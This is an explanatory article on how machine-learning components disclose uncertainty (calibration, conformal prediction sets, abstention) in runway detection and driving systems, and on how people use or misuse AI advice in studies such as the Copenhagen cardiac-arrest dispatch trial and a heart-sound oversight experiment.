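A calibrated probability is the most flexible form of disclosure because the detector's designers don't have to know how serious each kind of error is for each user. A pilot can act on a probability of 1%, while a program that counts vehicles can use a threshold of 50%. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites a known result that supports this. If a forecast is calibrated and the aim is the best average outcome, no rule that uses only the forecast does better than acting as if the forecast were the true probability.

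A system that relies on one component's probability can make worse decisions than one that also uses other information, even if that probability is correct on average. Suppose a camera's 5% probability that a vehicle is present is correct on average, but radar also has a return in a quarter of these cases. A vehicle might then be present in 20% of the cases with a radar return and in none of the others. The pilot could safely land in the three quarters of cases without a return, but would go around every time if relying on the camera's figure alone. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the most informative probability takes all the available information into account.

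Neural networks don't automatically produce calibrated probabilities. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from Airbus, explains that a typical detector gets its confidence score by multiplying its score for the presence of an object by its score for the object's type. The result often overstates or understates the true uncertainty and comes with no guarantee.

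### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without requiring the network's scores to be correct. It turns them into a prediction set, which is a list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Hullman and colleagues describe the most common version, which for a detector with the labels "clear", "vehicle" and "aircraft" works like this:

1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.
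2. For each image, they calculate how badly the network did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. They sort these 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set includes every label that the network gives a probability of at least 10%. A sharp image of an empty runway might produce the set {clear}, and a hazy one {clear, vehicle}.

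In general, with *n* images and a permitted error rate of *α*, the threshold is the score at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The guarantee is:

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the calibration images were equally likely to come in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 lowest. This holds even for a poor network, but its sets will be large and uninformative.

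Exchangeability fails if the new images come from a different season or airport. It also fails if the calibration images all come from a few landings, since images from one approach share the same light and vehicles.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all images. If 90% of landings are by day, a detector whose sets contain the true label 99% of the time by day and 59% of the time at night still reaches 95% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers misread the guarantee as applying to each individual case.

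This is a serious weakness for rare hazards. If one landing in 100,000 has a vehicle on the runway, a detector that always outputs the set {clear} includes the true label 99.999% of the time. Engineers can instead require 95% coverage among landings with a vehicle, but they then need at least 19 calibration examples of such landings, or 999 for 99.9% coverage. With fewer, only the set of all labels meets the guarantee.

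Prediction sets work better when the next component needs something like a safety margin. Zouzou and colleagues studied a landing system that detects the runway in an image, crops the image to it, and then locates the runway's corners to calculate the aircraft's position. If the crop cuts off two corners, the position becomes unreliable. To prevent this, they use conformal prediction to enlarge the detected box until it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability. The box can miss on any of its four sides, so they again use the union bound and split the permitted error among the sides. For 95% probability overall, each side must hold with 98.75% probability. A very large margin would also do harm, because the corners are harder to locate precisely in a loose crop.

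### Acting on a prediction set

A set doesn't indicate which of its members are more likely, so the downstream component needs a rule for acting on it. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule for some cautious users is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. These users want a result they can count on with a probability of, say, 95%, and accept whatever happens in the other 5% of cases.

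For the landing, that rule can be disastrous. If the set is {clear} at 95%, the worst outcome of continuing is a cost of 0 and the worst outcome of going around is 1, so the rule is to continue. It ignores the up to 5% of cases in which the set is wrong. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, include them. They show that the highest expected cost consistent with the guarantee is:

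worst cost inside the set + *α* × (worst cost outside the set − worst cost inside the set)

The second term is nonzero only if the worst outcome lies outside the set. For continuing, the formula gives 0 + 0.05 × (100 − 0) = 5. Going around has a loss of 1 in every case, so the pilot should go around even though the set contains only "clear". With these losses, the pilot should land on {clear} only if *α* is below 1%. The derivation requires the guarantee to hold for each kind of input separately, which is generally impossible to ensure, so in practice Wang and Dobriban use sets whose guarantee holds on average across inputs.

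On chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions, the two rules performed similarly when the worst error carried a penalty of 10. When the penalties for severe errors were ten times larger, the in-set rule got sharply worse as *α* increased, while the paper's own rule stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. The results were similar in a simple driving test that used photographs of traffic.

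They also tried acting directly on the model's probabilities after calibrating them. With the original costs, this approach had the lowest average cost but made the worst mistakes far more often than their own method did. With the higher costs, their method nearly matched its average. Good probabilities are therefore hard to beat on average cost, and the advantage of sets is that they protect against mistakes when the probabilities are wrong. They chose the costs themselves, and the tests involved no patients or cars.

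### Abstention

A component abstains when it declines to answer, as the runway detector does when it reports "unknown" because sun glare has washed out its camera image. The pilot still has to land or go around, so the harm abstaining causes depends on what happens next.

Suppose a controller can check the runway with perfect accuracy, and the check adds a loss of 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.3 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that a vehicle is on the runway, because the pilot still has to go around if there is one. Checking is better than continuing when *p* is above about 0.3%, and better than going around without checking when *p* is below 70%. If the check added a loss of more than 0.99, it would never be worthwhile. These thresholds depend on losses determined outside the detector, so a detector that abstains below a fixed level of confidence may abstain far too often or too rarely.

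*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes separating the model's classification from the operators' thresholds. The model classifies a text as YES, NO or TBD (to be determined), and learns when to answer TBD from training examples in which the evidence was insufficient. Operators then set and record their own thresholds outside the model. The model classified 82.6% of 44,597 test cases correctly. Its F1 score was lowest for TBD, at 0.796, compared with 0.831 for YES and 0.849 for NO. A model learns to abstain only in the kinds of cases it trained on, which would not include the new snowplough.

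Another approach lets a different part of the software decide when to reject an output. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) attaches a calibrated uncertainty to each point it locates on the runway. A runtime monitor adapted from satellite navigation then checks the points for inconsistencies and rejects faulty results. The monitor needs the uncertainties to distinguish a fault from ordinary imprecision.

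### From a system requirement to a component requirement

How good does a component's disclosure have to be? Deglurkar and colleagues start from a requirement on the whole system:

P(*C(u)* > *c*) < *α*

The probability that the cost of the final output exceeds a limit *c* must be lower than *α*. They then expand this probability over the situations that can occur:

Σ P(*C(u)* > *c* | *l*, *z*) × P(*l* | *z*) × P(*z*) < *α*

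The sum runs over all combinations of *l* and *z*. The scenario is *z*, for example whether another car is near or far, and P(*z*) is how common that scenario is. *l* describes how the component's stated uncertainty relates to its actual error. The first factor shows how well the downstream components cope, and engineers can estimate it by running those components on recorded data. The only unknown left is P(*l* | *z*), which describes the upstream component, so the inequality becomes a requirement on that component. This requirement is a probabilistic version of the quotient from the braking example.

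Suppose a landing aid must fail on fewer than 5% of tracks, and its tracker fails on 2% of tracks when the detector's confidence scores are well calibrated and 40% when they are badly calibrated (these numbers are invented). If *q* is the share of badly calibrated tracks, the requirement is 0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* < 0.05, so *q* must be below 7.9%. A better tracker that fails on only 10% of the badly calibrated tracks would raise that limit to 37.5%. Whether a detector is acceptable can therefore depend on the tracker that uses its scores.

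Deglurkar and colleagues found this pattern in the real runway system. They measured the calibration error of the detector's scores for each track in 12 test landings, and counted a failure if the tracker's probability was off by more than 0.4. Failures increased with calibration error, most steeply for the "naive" tracker, which converts each score *s* directly into the odds *s* / (1 − *s*). The "regression" and "histogram" trackers, which use the mean and variance of recent scores, were less sensitive to this error.

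### The same signal used in different ways

Using the detector's scores did not always help. The researchers compared the three trackers with a fourth that ignores the scores, and also made the images lighter or darker to see how much change each system could tolerate:

| Tracker | Miss rate | False positive rate | Brightness changes with acceptable misses | Brightness changes with acceptable false positives |
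|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores scores | 21.7% | 4.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Naive | 28.6% | 3.2% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77.4% | 55.6% |
| Histogram | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82.3% | 16.9% |

The naive tracker missed more objects than the one that received no uncertainty information. The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the reduction in misses appears to outweigh the extra false alarms. However, the recordings contained many more vehicles than ordinary landings do, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the errors in service.

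The tracker that ignores the scores also tolerated the widest range of brightness on both measures, probably because changes in brightness make the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there, and a tracker can do little to correct those errors. The naive tracker's 0% is harder to interpret, since it had the fewest false positives at normal brightness. The method counts a change as acceptable only at 90% confidence, and it had data from just 11 brightness levels.

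The driving system has a forecaster that predicts where another car will go and a planner that chooses a path. Deglurkar and colleagues measured the forecast's uncertainty in two ways, by the spread around the most likely path and by how evenly the forecast is divided among several possible manoeuvres. They gave each measure to two planners. As uncertainty increases, the "avoiding" planner stays further from the other car, while the "lane-keeping" planner concentrates on staying in the centre of its lane.

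The table shows average costs, in hundredths, relative to those of a planner that knew the other car's true future path. Lower is better, and a negative figure means a lower cost than that planner's. The safety cost depends on the distance to other road users, and the overall cost also includes progress, lane position and control effort.

| Uncertainty measure | Planner | Overall cost | Safety cost |
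|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread | Avoiding | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spread | Lane-keeping | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Manoeuvres | Avoiding | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Manoeuvres | Lane-keeping | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The spread measure improved safety slightly with the avoiding planner but made it much worse with the lane-keeping planner. The manoeuvre-based measure gave the best safety result of all with the avoiding planner, but also the worst overall driving. Nobody could have predicted these results from the forecaster's calibration alone.

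A requirement derived this way from safety cost alone would accept a forecaster that always reports high uncertainty, because the avoiding planner leaves more room and gets a better safety score as the stated uncertainty rises. The overall cost penalises such a forecaster because it makes the car drive badly. Engineers therefore have to account for the drawbacks of excessive caution, just as the landing example accounts for those of a go-around. The results are also limited to open-loop tests.

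### Confidence laundering

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that information about uncertainty is lost when language-model agents hand off work to one another. The paper uses "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision reaches the next component in a form that looks certain. The labels that Uber's software passed to its path-prediction component fit this description.

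In one of their examples, an agent has to choose among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case and 36%, 34% and 30% in another, but sends the same query both times. The next component can't distinguish the two cases by any calculation that uses only the query.

Another example is the question of where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent might report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A checker could then confirm Zimmer's birthplace without learning that the question was ambiguous.

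The researchers tested how well a model's uncertainty can be detected from what it passes to the next component. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times by searching the web, and labelled a question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the first model passed on. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen stable one, where 0.5 is chance.

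| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that agents should pass on part of their internal state, because a single number loses too much information. Their experiment supports the claim that an answer alone hides doubt. It also shows that the particular score they used was poor, but it is weak evidence against single numbers in general. The researchers created the "uncertain" label by applying a cut-off to one number, the entropy of the 20 answers. Passing on that number would have given a perfect result, though it would have required answering every question 20 times.

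The accuracy figures also need a baseline. In the researchers' breakdown, 77% to 82% of questions counted as uncertain under a strict definition. If the test used a similar definition, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have done about as well as the one that received a description in words. Variation among answers is also an imperfect sign of error, since a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. Internal states are useful only if the next component can read them, which often rules out models from different companies.

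Their proposed evaluation does not depend on internal states. They want benchmarks to score the hand-off, including how often the next component accepts a shaky decision, how often it recovers, whether its requests for clarification are justified, and how far an error spreads. They also want the hand-off to include the kind of doubt, because an ambiguous question calls for clarification and weak evidence calls for another search. They haven't yet tested a system on these measures. For the landing aid, the equivalent score would be the share of doubtful detections that the tracker turns into a confident "clear".

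### What if the stated confidence is unreliable?

Passing on an inaccurate uncertainty estimate may be worse than passing on none, as the naive tracker's miss rate suggests. This is a real concern for language models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three produced confidence consistently higher than the success rate. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that estimated their chances of success after seeing a proposed solution were less well calibrated than agents that did so beforehand. A check at the end of a task may therefore give the least reliable estimate.

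Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. If an agent succeeds in 70% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, engineers can replace 95% with 70%. This works as long as higher confidence goes with a higher success rate, and the study of clarification seeking found that the scores were still useful for ranking. Ranking alone isn't enough for the pilot, who needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1%. Engineers must redo the correction when the model or its tasks change.

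No correction can help if a component's stated confidence carries no information. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study, six leading models had to judge the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed so much between models that it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. The task was unusual, and other evidence is more favourable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the overall evidence as mixed. It reports that large models are roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts but less reliable after training on human feedback.

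Developers can also train for calibration directly. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trains tool-using agents by rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents state their confidence at every step of a task, then scores each statement against the final outcome with a rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score. This made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure in several environments. Such training needs many successes and failures, which an agent can produce by attempting thousands of tasks in simulation. A landing aid in service, however, may operate for years before it encounters a vehicle on the runway.

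## What happens when the next step is a person?

The runway tracker applies the same rule to every box from the detector. A pilot may miss a warning, misread it, reject it or act on it without checking, and may respond differently at the end of a long shift. How much an advisory model contributes therefore depends on what people do with its advice, however well calibrated its probabilities are.

### How people lose or misuse advice

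*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

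Such a tool can fail the controller even if every sequence it recommends is good. The sequence may change too often for the controller to follow, or the controller may not have time to understand it. After several such episodes, some controllers will stop looking at the tool, and others will accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues call these responses disuse and misuse. The recipient of the "stop" call before the LaGuardia crash also didn't understand the warning in time.

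Researchers can often tell what went wrong by comparing people who work with and without the model:

| Problem | When the model is right | When the model is wrong | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore the advice | No improvement | No harm | Few people open or follow it |
| The advice arrives too late | No improvement, even if people agree with it | No harm | Most decisions come before the advice |
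| Alerts interrupt too often | An improvement that shrinks as false alarms accumulate | Little harm from each false alarm, but other work suffers | Responses become slower and rarer over time |
| People follow wrong advice | Improvement | Results fall below the unaided level | People rarely overrule the model |

The last row describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of checking carefully. Average accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases without help, 92% when a model gives them the right answer and 40% when it gives them the wrong one. If the model is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy rises to 86.8%, even though it falls from 80% to 40% in the cases where the model is wrong. If the model were right less than about 77% of the time, the doctors would do better without it.

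*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites two older studies in which wrong advice misled physicians. In one, experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In the other, correct advice made physicians more accurate at reading electrocardiograms, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were unaided.

### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

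In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it estimates the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. If the probability exceeds a threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. Early recognition matters because the dispatcher can then teach the caller to perform CPR while help is on the way.

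The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. On these calls it found more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised far more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests recognised) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly identified) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of alarms that were real arrests | 55.8% | 17.8% |

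The difference in specificity looks small, but arrests made up only 0.66% of calls, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = (0.850 × 0.0066) / (0.850 × 0.0066 + 0.026 × 0.9934) ≈ 0.178

More than four in five alerts were false. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to about 0.56%.

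In the trial itself, a random-number program decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert in each of 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. The main analysis covered the 654 calls that involved a confirmed arrest and met the other criteria:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
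| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Calculated from the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recognition runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

The more sensitive model made so little difference partly because dispatchers in the trial had little room to improve. The dispatchers' 77.5% covers all calls, including those the model missed. But only flagged calls entered the trial, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls without seeing an alert. Obeying every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10 points, the gap between model and dispatchers in their earlier study. A trial of this size would have detected the effect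 of obeying every alert, but it could easily miss a gain of two or three points.

Dispatchers also made little use of the alerts. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. In 22 calls they never recognised the arrest, even though the alert was on the screen. Late advice is therefore not the main explanation, at least on average. The pattern looks more like the problems in the first and third rows of the table, though the trial can't show whether a dispatcher overlooked an alert or considered it and disagreed.

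Disagreeing was often reasonable because most alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more patients would survive and on what those ambulances would otherwise have been doing. The main analysis left out false alerts, so it doesn't show how they affected the dispatchers' handling of other calls.

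The design may also have hidden part of the benefit. The same dispatchers handled calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden, so they could have learned from the alerts what to listen for and then recognised more arrests without them. The servers were too small for the workload, and the model did not process a quarter of all calls during the study, so any benefit in practice would have been limited to the other three quarters.

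Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more education about the tool. The model's alerts also came without reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a good alert from a bad one. Training can improve recognition even without a model. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a programme of education, simulation and feedback that raised recognition from 89% to 95% and cut the share of delayed recognitions from 21% to 6%. The programme and the Danish trial involved different calls, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but training is an obvious alternative to compare the model with.

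*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, still cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls as evidence that machine learning has clear potential here. Recorded calls are enough to measure a model's sensitivity, which the trial confirmed in live use, but they can't show whether dispatchers will act on its alerts.

### Doctors and a failing classifier

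In Copenhagen, people underused a model that was often right about cardiac arrests. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model that people have reason to trust begins to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

Researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still training under supervision and 11 were experienced. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy across four blocks of ten recordings without telling the participants. They did this by editing the recommendations, not by using a model that was really breaking down. In the last block, the sound and the picture beside it also came from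 different recordings, as a further clue that something was wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3%, below unaided accuracy |

Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, so guessing would give 50%. Unaided accuracy comes from the half of participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. It didn't change significantly from block to block, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

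For a question with two possible answers, a short formula links these results to how people treat advice. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong recommendations that people overrule, and *f* the share of its right ones that they overrule:

accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

People improve on the AI only if *h* / *f* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *h* is the share of wrong recommendations they overrule, *f* is the share of right ones they overrule, and *a* is the AI's accuracy. Oversight therefore gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI is 90% accurate, people have to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is 99% accurate, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

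The participants fell short of this standard in the first block. Their accuracy of 81.5% means they overruled between 10% and 21% of the right recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong ones. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they accepted 41.7% of them. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI, so automation bias doesn't account for the whole figure. But someone who had realised the AI was always wrong in that block could have reversed every recommendation and scored 100%.

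Few participants noticed the decline. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, and sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for disagreements the AI had caused.

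### Judging before seeing the advice

The researchers expected the participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation to be less likely to over-rely on it. Making people think through a case first is known as cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that it can reduce overreliance on AI.

In the last block, however, the participants who judged first were right in 52.1% of cases, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. But individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that judging first didn't help in this experiment.

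People in the heart-sound study who committed to a judgement first also gave up correct first impressions too easily. This complicates a common account of how doctors treat advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article, describes evidence that physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that agree with those impressions. If so, people who commit to a judgement first should be hard to mislead.

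The experiment differed from medical practice in that the participants had no patient in front of them, no vital signs and no time pressure. The AI's accuracy also fell quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. Some of these differences probably made the task harder than real oversight and others made it easier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen on a ward. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched sound and picture.

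Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight counts as successful if people with the AI either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. The first test is too weak by itself. Participants passed it in the last block by scoring 58.3% when the AI alone scored zero, but they would have done better without the AI. A hospital that can choose a doctor, an AI or both together should compare the pair with whichever does better alone.

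If individual doctors can't reliably see a decline, someone else has to look for it. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also monitor the system, since they can see shifts across many patients that no single doctor would notice.

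In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes testing reviewers by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. Reviewers would have to catch 29 inserted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such errors. The errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and frequent tests could make reviewers more alert than usual. In a hospital, staff would also have to remove each inserted error before it could affect a patient.

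### When people stop opening the tool

Alerts appear automatically, but many decision aids do nothing until someone opens them. One example is SHAKED, a system of several large language models that makes suggestions to emergency doctors. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week evaluation of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the software.

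Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster in the unit with the software, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. A doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. Yesil blames fatigue for the overall decline, but tiredness within a shift doesn't explain a decline from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the software helped with. They used it selectively, with the odds of use about three times higher for radiology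 consultations.

Low use reduces a tool's average benefit. If a tool saves 20 minutes per use and doctors use it for 30% of patients, the average saving is 6 minutes. A trial would then need about 11 times as many patients to detect the saving as it would if doctors used the tool for every patient. The average falls less if doctors choose the cases where the tool helps most. So although the unchanged length of stay shows that accurate suggestions weren't enough to speed up the department, it doesn't prove that SHAKED's suggestions were useless.

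*A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports stronger claims from the system's developers. They say that in its first six months at Rambam hospital in Haifa, the system cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Both accounts could be true, because these measures differ from total length of stay. The evaluation is better evidence because it had a comparison unit, although Yesil doesn't describe the allocation of patients as random.

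Use is also low outside emergency departments. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya used an AI tool in 47% of visits eight months after its introduction. Some bypassed it because they felt confident about the case. That may be a sensible way to save time, but it fails when confident clinicians are wrong. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, reports that a trial of AI decision support in Kenyan primary care found no benefit over standard care.

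### Alert burden and defaults

Developers might respond to low use by making a tool harder to ignore, but this adds to the alert burden, the time and attention that alerts take from other work. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, clinicians worry about tools that fill their priority lists with junk or require them to recheck every area an AI highlights on an X-ray. They would prefer a tool that checks their own reading for mistakes.

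Each alert immediately takes up the time of the person who receives it, but only a few patients benefit. Suppose each alert takes 30 seconds to check and 18% of alerts are real. Staff then spend almost three minutes checking alerts for every real case. If they would have recognised nine out of ten of those cases anyway, as the Copenhagen dispatchers did, they spend nearly half an hour for each case they would otherwise have missed. An evaluation that counts only the cases an alert caught leaves out this time.

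How a tool fits into people's work may matter more than how forcefully it prompts them. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review from October 2026, found a clear difference between decision-support tools built into hospital procedures and tools that only issued passive alerts. One study linked a built-in tool for pneumonia to 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In another, prompts triggered by a model raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. The review compares different tools for different tasks, so how hospitals introduced them may not fully explain the difference.

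A more radical option is to change what happens if nobody responds. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a hospital system that calls the emergency team automatically when a model predicts that a patient is deteriorating, so nobody on the ward has to notice the alert and pass it on. The system was associated with lower inpatient mortality, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The emergency team also received more calls, and it now has to deal with the false alarms.

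### Does showing confidence help?

If people could see the model's confidence in each answer, they might learn when to overrule it. In an invented example, a model is 90% accurate overall and marks each answer as high or low confidence, while a doctor is 80% accurate on both high- and low-confidence cases.

| | Share of cases | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Whose answer to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
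| High confidence | 80% | 98% | 80% | Model's |
| Low confidence | 20% | 58% | 80% | Doctor's |

Following the last column gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%, which is better than either the model or the doctor alone. This improvement depends on how informative the labels are and how accurate the doctor is on the cases that are hard for the model. If the labels carry no information and the model is 90% accurate on both kinds of case, the same rule gives 88%, which is worse than the model alone. If the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the doctor, whose accuracy on them is only 60%, the combination reaches 90.4%.

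The doctor also has to follow the rule, and there is much less evidence about whether doctors do. The heart-sound participants saw a single accuracy figure, 96%, at the start. They couldn't use it to identify which cases to doubt, and it stayed the same while the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it led participants to overestimate the AI, but they had no comparison group that didn't see the figure. They recommend adding uncertainty indicators to such systems but did not test any. It remains unknown whether a confidence figure for each recording would have led participants to overrule the AI more selectively.

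People also need to judge their own competence. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* cites earlier work in which clinicians were generally accurate at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. In the heart-sound study, however, participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers had not become significantly less accurate. A doctor who loses confidence in this way might defer to the AI in cases where the doctor's own judgement is better.

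### Can people and AI together beat both?

Several studies show that people can do better with AI than without it. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient-care tasks than physicians without it, and spent more time on each case. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that triage nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials in which colonoscopies with AI revealed more polyps than conventional colonoscopies did.

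These comparisons show that people do better with the AI than without it, but showing that the combination beats the AI requires a third group of results, from the AI working by itself. In the heart-sound study, which has all three, the combination never beat both the AI and unaided participants. It did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than unaided participants in the other three. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for comparable findings.

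The Copenhagen calls offer a partial exception. If the service sent a full response whenever either the dispatcher or the model suspected a cardiac arrest, it would miss only the arrests that both missed, as with a camera backed up by a radar. The 54 additional arrests show that the model would have caught some that the dispatchers didn't. But the service would also respond to false alarms from both, so sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall. This calculation also assumes that dispatchers would follow the model's alerts, whereas the real dispatchers gained little from them.

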